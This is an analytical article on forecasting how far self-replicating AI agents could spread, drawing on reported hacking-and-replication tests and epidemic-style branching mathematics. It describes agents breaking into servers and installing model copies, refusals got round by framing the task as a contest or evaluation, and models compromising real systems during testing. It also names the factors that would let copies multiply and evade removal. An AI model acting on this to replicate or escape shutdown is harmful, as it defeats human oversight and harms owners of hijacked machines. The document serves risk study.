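# Turning self-replication test results into forecasts of how far AI copies could spread

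## The question, and a projection of 13,000 copies in twelve hours

Self-replication, in AI safety, means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another computer without a person's help. Researchers worry about it mainly because it would make an AI harder to shut down. A developer can switch off a model in its own data centre, but if copies run on strangers' machines, someone has to find and stop every one. AI laboratories, government institutes and non-profit groups therefore test for the ability and publish success rates, which give the share of runs in which the AI ended up with a working copy on a second machine.

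Most readers of those rates want to know whether the copies would keep spreading or die out if somebody released such a system, how fast they would multiply, and how many machines they would reach. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they know how often a contact passes on an infection and want to predict the course of the epidemic. Much of their mathematics applies here, and past computer worms provide some real cases to check it against. In May 2026 one research group published both a set of success rates and a projection based on them, which came to 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Most of the subject concerns how to get from such rates to such a projection.

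### What a copy consists of

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, puts some frontier models at more than 5 trillion parameters, so they need data centres, while small open-weight models may have a few billion.

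An agent is a model joined to software, usually called a harness, that lets it run commands, read the results and keep working towards a goal, where a model alone would only answer. A working copy of an agent therefore needs the weights, the harness, the prompt that holds its instructions, and a machine with enough memory and processing power. For large models, that means a machine with GPUs, the specialised chips used in data centres. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) similarly requires a replica to be complete and functional, with its weights, application code and runtime environment all on the other machine. A copy is therefore an instance of the agent running on one machine with everything it needs to act, which excludes weights that are merely stored on a disk.

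A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without human action. It gets in through a flaw, installs itself and starts, and the new copy does the same to other machines. "Malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades," the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly told Futurism for *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, adding that nobody, to O'Reilly's knowledge, had yet done it in the wild with a language model on board. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) write that an AI worm would either carry its weights along or download them again from a public site. They also say the model would let the worm figure out unfamiliar devices on its own. Its size would be a drawback, since the weights of one model in the May 2026 tests take up about 119 gigabytes.

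### Palisade's experiment

Palisade Research, a group that studies the strategic capabilities and motivations of AI agents, ran the tests. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single prompt telling it to break into a particular server and set up a working model there. Each run used two simulated machines on an isolated network, one for the agent and one for the target. The target ran a web application in which the researchers had planted one low-difficulty flaw. They built four applications, each with a different common type of flaw, and the headline rates all come from the first.

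The researchers didn't tell the agent what the flaw was, but they gave it the target's name and address, so it didn't have to search for a target. They also left login details for the server inside the application, where a successful intruder would find them, and they concede that real web applications rarely expose such details this way. The target had no firewall for its web traffic, no limit on the rate of requests, no intrusion detection and no defender monitoring it.

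Air and colleagues tracked each run through eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the replication. A run succeeded if it reached the last milestone, which required the model on the target machine to answer requests. That model did not have to attack anything afterward.

| Model giving the commands | Runs | Refusals | Working installations among the rest | Weights it installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
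| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) | Qwen3.5-122B |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) | Qwen3.5-122B |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) | its own |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) | its own |

The last column matters because Claude and GPT agents have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight model instead. The 81% therefore measures how often Opus 4.6 succeeds in breaking into a server and installing Qwen there. Only the Qwen rows show an agent copying itself.

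The rates also age quickly. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released nine months before Opus 4.6, managed 2 of 36 on the same task.

Air and colleagues then tried a chain on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, outside the simulated network. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with one prompt and left it alone. It broke into the second machine, installed itself there and passed on the prompt. The new copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. Each break-in exploited a different type of flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there. Here too they had entered the address of the next target on every machine beforehand. The chain shows that a copy of a copy can still break in and reproduce, but a single completed run is little evidence of how often that would happen.

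### The simulator

On 8 May 2026, Palisade Research announced on X that it had built a simulator to see what would happen if the agents were as effective in the wild as in the test. The simulator uses each model's measured replication time and success rate, and assumes that copies make further copies and that "targets never run out". Under these assumptions, Opus produced 13,000 simulated replicas in twelve hours, a result the post called "a ceiling".

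The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports Palisade's reasons for calling it that. The test machines had weak defences, and the agents knew which ones to attack. An agent outside the test would have to find vulnerable machines with strong enough GPUs by itself, and better defences would stop most attempts immediately.

Going from one copy to 13,000 in twelve hours means doubling about every 53 minutes. Another twelve hours of the same growth would give about 170 million copies, and twelve more would give over two trillion, far more than the world's computers could hold. Targets must therefore run out at some point, possibly very early, but none of the simulator's inputs sets that point, which limits the projection's use as a forecast. Palisade was candid about the projection's status, and it may well be a sound ceiling for agents with those rates. But the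 ceiling is too high to rule out much, since an outbreak could end at three machines or take over every badly defended GPU server in the world and still fall below it.

### Four different forecasts

"How far could it spread?" can stand for at least four questions.

A forecast of spread can estimate four things. The first is the chance that spread takes hold at all, since the first copy may fail at everything it tries or lose its machine before anything works. The second is speed, usually given as a doubling time, which is how long the number of active copies takes to double during early growth. The third is reach, the total number of machines that ever host a copy. The fourth is duration, or how long any copies remain active, including the possibility that a few survive unnoticed for years.

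The simulator only helps estimate how fast copies spread. Palisade's description of it mentions no way for a copy to be lost. If copies are never lost and never run out of targets, spread eventually takes hold at any success rate above zero. Under those assumptions, there is no limit on how far copies spread or how long they keep spreading.

In practice, a replicator can also rank high on one of the four and low on another. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, looked at small models on cheap internet-connected devices such as Android TV boxes. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days, but to be hard to get rid of because it would have no central point to switch off. It would seem a minor problem if judged only by speed, but if judged by duration it might rank above Palisade's fast-moving agent, which needs expensive servers whose owners would presumably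 notice the load eventually.

Zhou and Freeman's evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. Nolan reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in a network of cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices in four of five trials, while smaller models completed individual steps but not the full sequence. The emulated devices accepted connections without a login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records both limits and notes that Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the setup was engineered to succeed.

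That is a fair description of the setup, and it applies to Palisade's too. How much it matters for a forecast depends on how many real devices are as open as the ones in the test, and neither side gave that number. If hardly any are, four successes in five trials are almost no evidence about spread, but if millions are, the objection is much weaker.

### Ability, inclination, and someone's decision to launch

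All of these rates describe what an agent can do when told to replicate. Palisade Research said explicitly that it tested the capability to hack and replicate, not the propensity. The chance that an agent would copy itself unasked is a separate quantity, and estimating it takes a different kind of evidence.

Xudong Pan of Fudan University and colleagues tested 32 models and found that 11 replicated themselves, according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). However, the prompts included lines like "prevent yourself from being killed", which comes close to asking a model to replicate. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tested whether models would approve a copy that would not help with the task. Unmodified models approved copying their own deployment 15% of the time and never approved copying an unrelated one. Models that had absorbed descriptions of themselves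 as something that can exist in many places were more willing. Approving a proposal does not show that a model would act on it.

Air and colleagues cite findings from the UK's AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts to self-replicate in its evaluations, even as the measured success rate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Based on these results, a rising success rate is poor evidence that models are becoming more inclined to self-replicate.

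A person who wants to launch an AI worm only needs the model to comply, whatever its own inclinations. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and the 19% figure excludes those runs. The refusals are informative about an agent acting on its own initiative, at least as a sign that the model often refuses this kind of task. They matter much less for a deliberate launch, because Air and colleagues found that presenting the task as a contest or a safety evaluation could get around them, and further training can remove refusals from an open-weight model altogether. A forecast about deliberate misuse can therefore reasonably use the rates that exclude refusals. Several outside experts consider deliberate misuse the more likely problem. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science, for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study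 finds*, that the realistic near-term concern is attackers using agents to speed up familiar kinds of intrusion.

A replication test could also release a copy by accident if its network were mistakenly left connected to the internet. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the environment connected. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Scientific American covered OpenAI's admission about an AI-led attack on Hugging Face, where many people download open-weight models.

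However the first copy gets out, the chance that it does is separate from how copies spread afterward. The success rates are evidence only about the spread.

### What the success rates leave out

An attempt here means one try by one copy to produce a new working copy on one target machine. Palisade's Qwen runs provide an estimate of the success rate per attempt, *p*, which is the share of attempts on a suitable machine that end in a new working copy. Forecasting spread also requires knowing how many attempts a copy makes. Each agent in the test had one target, but a copy outside the test might make hundreds of attempts, or lose the machine it runs on during the first.

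Most machines an agent tried would be unusable. The usable share, *v*, is the fraction of machines tried that have an exploitable flaw and can host a copy. Air and colleagues think the share of internet-facing servers with suitable GPUs is still small, and that finding ones that are reachable and exploitable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. A small usable share can drastically reduce the headline rate. If an agent succeeds on four in five usable machines, but only one machine in a hundred is usable, it will average 0.8 new copies per hundred attempts.

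Smaller models would raise the share of usable machines, but running a model on weak hardware can be slow. Zhou and Freeman had a model of 9 billion parameters get itself or another model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. But when they split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes, it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to The Dispute Index. An agent running at that speed would make few attempts in a day.

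Removal means the end of a copy for any reason, including detection, cleaning, shutdown or machine failure. Palisade's tests had no defenders, so they provide no estimate of removal. The experts who spoke to Live Science expected that moving such large files around a monitored company network would attract attention, which suggests that removal could come early in some places and very late in others. Attempts, usable share, success rate and removal together determine the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of new working copies that one copy produces before its removal.

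The remaining unknown is the quality of the copies. The projection of 13,000 assumes that every copy succeeds as often as Opus 4.6, but in the experiment Opus installed Qwen3.5-122B, which had a success rate of 19% on the same task. When copies of Qwen3.5-122B then attacked, the rate fell to 9% at the second step and 6% at the third, although the targets also changed, which may explain some of the drop. In the Anthropic experiments, by contrast, small models left notes for later copies, and Nolan reports that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

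## From step results to one success rate

Researchers usually report replication test results stage by stage, because agents that fail often complete some stages first. A forecast needs a single number, the success rate per attempt *p*. Multiplying the stage success rates gives *p* exactly if every run attempted the whole sequence, but gives only a guess, sometimes a poor one, if the researchers tested each ability separately.

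### Rates from complete runs

A step rate is the share of attempts that reach a stage, out of those that reached the previous stage. Air and colleagues list step rates for every model they tested. Qwen3.5-122B's 47 runs without a refusal against the first target went as follows:

| Stage | Runs reaching it | Step rate |
|---|---|---|
| Found the web application | 45 of 47 | 96% |
| Obtained login details | 34 of 45 | 76% |
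| Logged in to the target | 31 of 34 | 91% |
| Gained full control | 30 of 31 | 97% |
| Started a second agent to do the copying | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Located the model's files | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Transferred the weights | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Started the model | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Model answered requests | 9 of 9 | 100% |

When we multiply the fractions in the column, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving 9/47, or 19%. This works even if the stages strongly depend on one another, because each rate covers only the runs that passed the stage before. The step rates therefore add nothing to the estimate of *p*, because counting 9 successes in 47 runs gives the same result.

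Step results show where attempts fail and how much fixing a step might raise the overall success rate. Half of the Qwen3.5-122B runs that gained full control never started the second agent, while the smaller Qwen3.6-27B managed that stage in 27 of 28 runs. If Qwen3.5-122B did equally well there, with nothing else changed, its success rate would rise from 19% to about 37%. This estimate is uncertain because it assumes the additional runs would do as well at the later stages as the 15 that got through unaided. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after this handover to transfers timing out and agents running out of context (the limited amount of text a model can work with at once). Better software around the model could probably fix some of these failures.

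The table for GPT-5 shows why a break-in rate is a bad substitute for *p*. GPT-5 gained full control of the target in 45 of 47 runs and never got a model running there. Claude Opus 4 gained control in all 36 of its runs and finished two of them.

One of the published step rates is 119%. On the second target, 107 runs gained full control although only 90 had logged in, because the flaw in that application let runs bypass the login. The overall result is still 10 of 114, because the intermediate counts cancel when the step rates are multiplied. But 119% isn't a probability, and a what-if calculation that treated it as one would give a wrong result.

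### Whether to count refusals

With the refusals included, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 124 runs, or 7%. Both 7% and 19% are correct, and which one to use depends on who launches the copies and how.

A forecast of deliberate misuse can use the 19%, since refusals are not much of an obstacle there. The 7% suits a launch of the unmodified model with the same mixture of prompts Palisade used, if each new copy is as likely to refuse as the first. Refusals then reduce the spread at every generation, because a copy that refuses makes no further copies. However, later copies may be less likely to refuse if each copy passes on its prompt word for word. If refusal depends mainly on the wording, the descendants of a copy that complied have probably inherited a prompt that works, and 19% would be the better figure for them.

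The prompt's wording seems to affect refusals a great deal. Qwen3.5-122B never refused in 114 runs against the second target, but it refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third stage of the chain tests, where Air and colleagues suspect that the target's name in the prompt triggered the refusals. Its success rate at that stage was 6% if we exclude refusals and 1.4% if we count them. Counting refusals also changes how models compare. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B both score 33% when we exclude refusals, but GPT-5.4 falls to 15% and Qwen3.6-27B to 27% when we count them.

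Using 19% for a model that never refuses also assumes that the 77 refused runs would have succeeded as often as the other 47. The prompts differed in framing and in how much they told the second agent about what to copy. The 19% figure is too low if the model refused the more helpful prompts more often, and too high if it refused the less helpful ones more often.

### Scores for separate abilities

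The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a different approach in 2025 with *RepliBench*, which breaks replication across the internet into four abilities: getting hold of the weights, obtaining money or computing power, setting up on new machines, and staying active there. It tests these abilities with 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families. For example, the agent has to open a simulated cloud account, or deploy a copy of itself that can then deploy the next. AISI scores each family separately and doesn't claim that a model that passed every one could replicate from start to finish. It designed the benchmark mainly to support the inference that a model that fails at something necessary probably can't replicate.

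Even if a model's score on each step carries over unchanged to a complete run, the scores don't determine its chance of passing all *k* steps. That chance is at most the lowest score and at least the sum of the scores minus (*k* − 1), or zero if that result is negative. For example, a model might score 90%, 80%, 95% and 85% on four steps. If the other steps fail only in runs that also fail the 80% step, 80% of runs succeed. If no two failures fall in the same run, 10 + 20 + 5 + 15 = 50% of runs fail and 50% succeed. If the steps are independent, multiplying the scores gives the correct success rate, 58%.

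Those bounds are fairly tight because there are few steps and the scores are high. With four scores of 60%, the joint rate could be anything from zero to 60%, and the product is 13%. With twenty scores of 95%, it could be anything from zero to 95%, and the product is 36%.

When the same factor helps several steps succeed, the true overall success rate is higher than the product of the step rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case in which one hidden factor decides whether two steps both succeed or both fail. If each step succeeds at rate *r*, the pair also succeeds at rate *r*, whereas multiplying the step rates would give *r*². How carelessly a server is run might be such a factor, if careless servers are both easier to enter and less likely to interrupt a large transfer.

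It is doubtful that scores from separate tests carry over to a full run, because each test starts the agent from a position that someone else prepared. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), agents had to find a software flaw and repair it. Claude Opus 4.5 made a successful repair in 82.3% of cases when the researchers supplied a demonstration of the flaw and the crash report. Starting from nothing, it triggered a crash in 24.9% of cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 20%, close to the 19.2% of full runs that ended with a repair that stopped the crash and passed the software's tests. But only 7.6% of full runs repaired the flaw that the benchmark was about. The supplied demonstration had already identified the right flaw, so the product left out the difficulty of finding it. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar "composition gap" in mathematics, where models that can solve each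 part of a problem separately may still fail at the whole.

Multiplying step success rates can also underestimate the overall success rate. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, studied a method that starts the agent at each milestone and multiplies the success rates. They compared its estimates with 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. The estimates were good for nine of the ten tasks when a complete run counted as successful only if it passed every milestone in order. When any correct final answer counted, the estimates were too low for seven of the ten, because agents had reached the answer by other routes. Palisade's agents also took another route when they skipped the login.

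Success rates measured on individual steps predict success on a long sequence well when the steps are all alike. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) measured the error rate on a random sample of moves in the Towers of Hanoi, a disk-moving puzzle. The correct position before every move was known, and the error rate barely changed as the puzzle grew. Replication, by contrast, has few steps, all different, and each starts from the state the previous one left.

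### AISI's results, then and since

According to *RepliBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the original tests. With ten tries at each task, it scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. No model passed the simulated bank identity check. If a replicator had to pass such a check, the upper bound on its success rate would have been close to zero. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

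That conclusion is now out of date. The rise from 5% to 60% that AISI measured covers 11 of the 20 evaluations, and according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. These seem to be the latest public figures for the benchmark. In 2026, Palisade's agents completed whole sequences without needing to pass an identity check or make a payment, because they took over somebody else's machine. The steps an agent must complete depend on the route it takes, so a score of zero on the identity check never limited replication by this route.

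The 60% can't serve as *p* because it is an overall rate across separate, simplified tasks. Models were also weakest at the later stages, setting up on new machines and keeping access to them, which matter most for spread. In Palisade's tests of two models released in the same year, Claude Opus 4 completed the full sequence in 6% of runs and GPT-5 in none. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ and AISI doesn't name its two models, but using 60% as the success rate per attempt in 2025 would probably have been too high by a factor of ten or more.

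### Ten tries at the same machine

RepliBench reports pass@10 scores, meaning a task counts as solved if at least one of ten tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *q*, then pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰. A pass@10 of 50% therefore corresponds to a success rate of 6.7% per try.

That conversion also requires all the tasks to be equally hard. If the model instead always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, its pass@10 and its success rate on a single try are both 50%. As long as the tries at each task are independent, a pass@10 of 50% is consistent with any average success rate per try from 6.7% to 50%.

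Real results tend to be uneven across tasks. In *Bank-World* (2026), a Claude Opus model made eight tries at each of 25 banking tasks. It solved six tasks every time and never solved eight others. If all the tasks had been equally hard, a success rate high enough to produce six perfect records would have made it extremely unlikely that the model would fail even one task on all eight tries.

A common model lets the success rate vary from target to target according to a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β, that set its shape. The average success rate is α/(α + β). In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit such a "beta-binomial" model to the number of successes on each problem and use it to predict the results of many more tries. If the first *n* tries on a target fail, the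 chance that the next one succeeds is α/(α + β + *n*). This chance falls with every failure because each one is further evidence that the target is hard.

A beta distribution with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 has an average success rate of 20%, close to Qwen3.5-122B's. Under this distribution, more than a third of machines have success rates below 1%, while some are nearly certain to be compromised.

| Tries at one machine | Success if every machine has a rate of 20% | Success if rates vary around an average of 20% |
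|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 10 | 89% | 46% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 66% |

When rates vary, the second try has a 10% chance of success after one failure, and the tenth has a 2% chance after nine. On a machine with a true rate of 1%, ten tries succeed less than 10% of the time. Ten tries at one machine produce 0.46 new copies on average, while one try at each of ten machines produces 2. Moving on quickly is better for the replicator if other suitable machines are easy to find. Air and colleagues doubt that they are.

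*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) shows that the chance of failing every try at a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. Averaged over problems of unequal difficulty, that chance can shrink far more slowly, because the hardest problems account for most of the remaining failures. If the problems' success rates per try follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the average after *k* tries shrinks roughly as *k* to the power −α.

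The values in the table are illustrative, but they may not be extreme. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) ran 144 matched pairs of agent actions from saved checkpoints, and the two results agreed in 134 pairs. The second run succeeded in 89 of the 144 pairs overall, but in only 4 of the 53 where the first run had failed. The correlation between the two runs is therefore about 0.85, compared with the 0.5 implied by the beta distribution above.

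Both figures are for tries that start from scratch, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude agents that learn from their mistakes. An agent that remembers what went wrong could do better on a second try, particularly if the first one left it partway into the system. If tries are independent, Qwen3.5-122B would succeed at least once in two tries from scratch 35% of the time. That would rise to 39% if a run that had gained full control could keep it for the second try.

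Keeping progress after a failure helps much more when there are many unlikely steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare two chains of *k* steps, one where every failure sends the agent back to the start and one where the agent keeps its progress. If each step succeeds with a small probability *s*, the chance of finishing within *B* step attempts is roughly *B* × *s*ᵏ with restarts and (*B* × *s*)ᵏ/*k*! without them, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. For four steps at 1% each and 20 step attempts, an exact calculation gives about one in 6 million with restarts and one in 23,000 with progress kept. A forecast therefore has to specify how much progress the agent keeps after a failed attempt. If a defender locks the agent out after a failure, for instance, the first formula applies.

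The success rate also depends on how long each attempt can run. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they could use 10 million tokens or more. If a score is still rising when the testers stop the run, the reported rate is a lower bound. Longer attempts can raise the success rate, but a copy that spends longer on each machine will attempt fewer machines in a day. A forecaster should take *p* and the time per attempt from the same runs, because combining a success rate from long runs with the speed of short ones would assume performance that no test has shown.

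### How precise a few dozen runs can be

Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs, or 81%, with a 95% interval of about 65% to 90%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, or 19%, with an interval of 10% to 33%. Because the reproduction number *R* is proportional to the success rate *p*, the threefold range for Qwen3.5-122B produces a threefold range in its forecast *R*, even before including uncertainty in the other factors.

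These are Wilson intervals, the kind Air and colleagues use, which give sensible results for small samples. For GPT-5's 0 of 47, the textbook formula based on the normal distribution gives an interval from zero to zero, as if 47 failures proved that success was impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using that formula for AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Zero successes in 47 attempts is weak reassurance, because an agent with a true success rate of about 6% would fail 47 times in a row one time in twenty. A copy with that success rate that tried thirty suitable machines would produce almost two new copies on average.

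Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how much reassurance such a record gives, using a 2024 self-proliferation test in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They can say with 97.5% confidence that a model's chance of completing the task is at most 1% over at least 169 step attempts if failures send it back to the start, or over 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures also assume that no step is easier in real use than in the test, regardless of what happened earlier, which can't be checked from the test itself.

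All of these calculations treat runs as independent, which they may not be. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) lists correlated runs and the mix of tasks among five things that can bias estimates from repeated runs. Palisade's runs share their prompts and, more importantly, their target. All 47 of Qwen3.5-122B's runs were against one application with one planted flaw, so the interval of 10% to 33% describes how it would do against that application again. Against the second application the rate was 9%, with an interval of about 5% to 15%, though there the attackers were copies that an earlier agent had set up. Another hundred runs against the first application would narrow its interval considerably, but we would still know little about how the model would do against a new target. A few runs on each of thirty different targets would be more useful for a forecast and would also provide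 the data needed to estimate α and β.

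## The reproduction number and the chance that spread dies out

Whether copies keep spreading depends mostly on the reproduction number *R*, the average number of successors each copy leaves. If *R* is 1 or less, every line of copies eventually dies out. If *R* is above 1, a line can still die out by chance while it is small, but it may also grow until usable machines run short. The success rate per attempt, *p*, is one of four inputs to *R*, and we probably know it best.

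### Calculating *R*

The simplest formula multiplies the four inputs:

*R* = machines tried per day × days before removal × usable share (*v*) × success rate per attempt (*p*)

Suppose a copy tries 20 machines a day for 10 days and succeeds on a third of the usable ones (*p* = 0.33), as Qwen3.6-27B did in Palisade's tests. If every machine is usable, *R* is 200 × 0.33 = 66. If only one machine in a thousand is usable, *R* is 0.066, and about 94% of copies disappear without leaving a successor. *R* reaches 1 when about 1.5% of machines are usable.

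The 20 tries a day and the 10 days are both invented figures. Twenty tries a day is plausible because it allows 72 minutes per try, and each hop took about 54 minutes on average in the chain that Air and colleagues ran across four rented machines. We have much less evidence for the 10 days.

Because the inputs multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes *R* tenfold. A few dozen test runs can usually estimate *p* for a given target to within a factor of two or three, but a guess at the usable share could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A survey of real machines would therefore improve most forecasts more than another round of replication tests.

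A new copy should count towards *R* only if it makes attempts of its own. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) builds this into its definition of a population, where copying weights or restarting a system adds nothing unless the result can help add further systems. Most of Palisade's runs didn't require this, but in one variant the agent also had to launch the next attacker itself. Qwen3.5-122B managed this in 2 of 32 runs (6%), compared with 19% in the standard runs. The difference may be chance, because the 95% interval for 2 successes in 32 runs is about 2% to 20%, which includes 19%. If it is real, *R* for that model is only a third of what the 19% rate implies.

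### When checking a machine is cheaper than attacking it

The simple formula assumes that a copy spends a full attempt on every machine, including the useless ones. Earlier worms spent almost no time on useless machines. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi simulated the 2001 worm Code Red at six scans a second, where a scan is a quick check of one internet address. At that rate, an infected machine would check about 19,000 addresses in the time one of Palisade's hops took. An AI copy could probably also rule out most machines quickly and use its slow attacks only on the rest.

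Let *c* be the time a check takes, *a* the time an attack takes, and *T* the time before removal. If the copy attacks only usable machines, it spends *c* + *va* on the average machine, and

*R* = *Tvp* / (*c* + *va*)

If a check takes 10 seconds, an attack takes 72 minutes and the other numbers stay the same, a usable share of one in a thousand gives an *R* of about 20, compared with 0.066 under the simple formula. The threshold falls from one usable machine in 66 to about one in 28,000. If checks take almost no time, *R* approaches *Tp*/*a*, which is 66 here, however rare usable machines are.

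These results assume that the checks are never wrong. If 1% of unusable machines pass the check, the copy spends three quarters of its time attacking machines it can't use. When one in a thousand machines is usable, *R* then drops from 20 to 5, and the threshold rises to about one in 5,300. A forecast therefore needs to include how long checks take and how often they are wrong, as well as how often attacks succeed. Palisade's tests didn't measure the checks, because the agents already had their targets' addresses.

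### Why a success rate of 81% is not an *R* of 0.81

Each of Palisade's runs was one attempt on a usable machine, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of them. That success rate equals *R* only if each copy makes exactly one such attempt in its life, in which case *R* would be 0.81 and the spread would die out. A copy with the same success rate that attacked two usable machines would have an *R* of 1.62.

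If nobody ever removes a copy, *R* can reach 1 even with a small *p*, because the number of days in the formula has no limit, but this may take a very long time. In the simple formula, with 20 tries a day, one usable machine in a thousand and *p* = 0.33, a copy has to last about 152 days for *R* to reach 1. With *p* = 0.01, it has to last almost 14 years. A small *p* therefore limits spread much more on a server that somebody rebuilds every month than on one that everyone has forgotten.

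*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which nothing removed the copies. The researchers released one agent, driven by an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and left it for seven days. Only 44% of attempts gained administrator control, but copies kept returning to machines where earlier attempts had failed. Over 15 runs, an average of 20.4 machines ended up running a copy, and the longest lines of copies reached seven generations.

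Every machine in that network had at least one planted flaw, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The experiment is good evidence that persistence can make up for unreliable attacks, but very weak evidence about *R* on a defended network. Even on this undefended network, persistence had limits, and about 13 machines in an average run never hosted a copy.

### The Galton–Watson process

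*R* is an average, and the chance of extinction also depends on how much individual copies differ from that average. To calculate that chance, we need a branching process, a model in which each individual independently leaves a random number of offspring. The standard version is the Galton–Watson process, which Francis Galton and Henry William Watson developed in the 1870s to study why aristocratic surnames disappeared. They wrongly concluded that every surname would eventually die out. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had published the correct answer in 1845.

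The model starts from an offspring distribution: a copy leaves no new copies with probability *a*₀, one with probability *a*₁, two with probability *a*₂, and so on. The generating function packs these probabilities into one expression:

*G*(*s*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*s* + *a*₂*s*² + *a*₃*s*³ + …

Let *s* be the chance that a line started by one copy dies out. This happens if the first copy leaves no new copies, or leaves one whose line dies out, or leaves two whose lines both die out, and so on. Because the lines are independent, two lines both die out with probability *s*², three with *s*³, and so on. Adding up the cases gives *s* = *G*(*s*).

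One solution is always *s* = 1, because the probabilities in the distribution add up to 1. The extinction probability is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. The chance that spread has died out by the first generation is *G*(0), by the second *G*(*G*(0)), and so on. These probabilities increase from zero, so their limit is the first solution at or above zero.

The threshold follows from the shape of *G*, which has slope *R* at *s* = 1 and never curves downward. If *R* is at most 1, the only solution is *s* = 1 and extinction is certain, unless every copy leaves exactly one successor. If *R* is above 1, a smaller solution exists and the line has some chance of surviving.

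For example, suppose a copy leaves two new copies with probability 75% and none with probability 25%, so that *R* = 1.5. The equation *s* = 0.25 + 0.75*s*² has solutions 1/3 and 1. One line in three therefore dies out. Most of those lines die out early, with 25% of all lines gone by the first generation and nearly 32% by the third.

### Uneven numbers of new copies

Two replicators with the same *R* can have very different chances of dying out. The table compares three offspring distributions that all have an *R* of 1.5.

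| Offspring distribution | Copies that leave no successor | Extinction from 1 copy | From 5 copies | From 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 22% | 42% | 1.3% | 0.02% |
| Geometric | 40% | 67% | 13% | 1.7% |
| Negative binomial, *k* = 0.1 | 76% | 93% | 70% | 50% |

The Poisson distribution applies when every copy makes the same large number of tries and each try has the same small chance of producing a new copy. The example of 20 tries a day for exactly 10 days fits this description and has an *R* of 1.5 if 2.3% of machines are usable. The generating function is *G*(*s*) = e^(*R*(*s* − 1)), and we have to solve *G*(*s*) = *s* numerically.

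Copies are unlikely to all last exactly 10 days. If a copy produces new copies at a steady rate and faces the same risk of removal every day, some copies vanish within hours and others last for months. The number of new copies each copy makes then has a geometric distribution, and the extinction probability is 1/*R*. *Predicting the Impact of Measures Against P2P Networks on the Transient Behaviors* (Altman, Nain and colleagues, 2010) uses this model for files that spread between users of file-sharing networks, where a user leaving corresponds to a removal.

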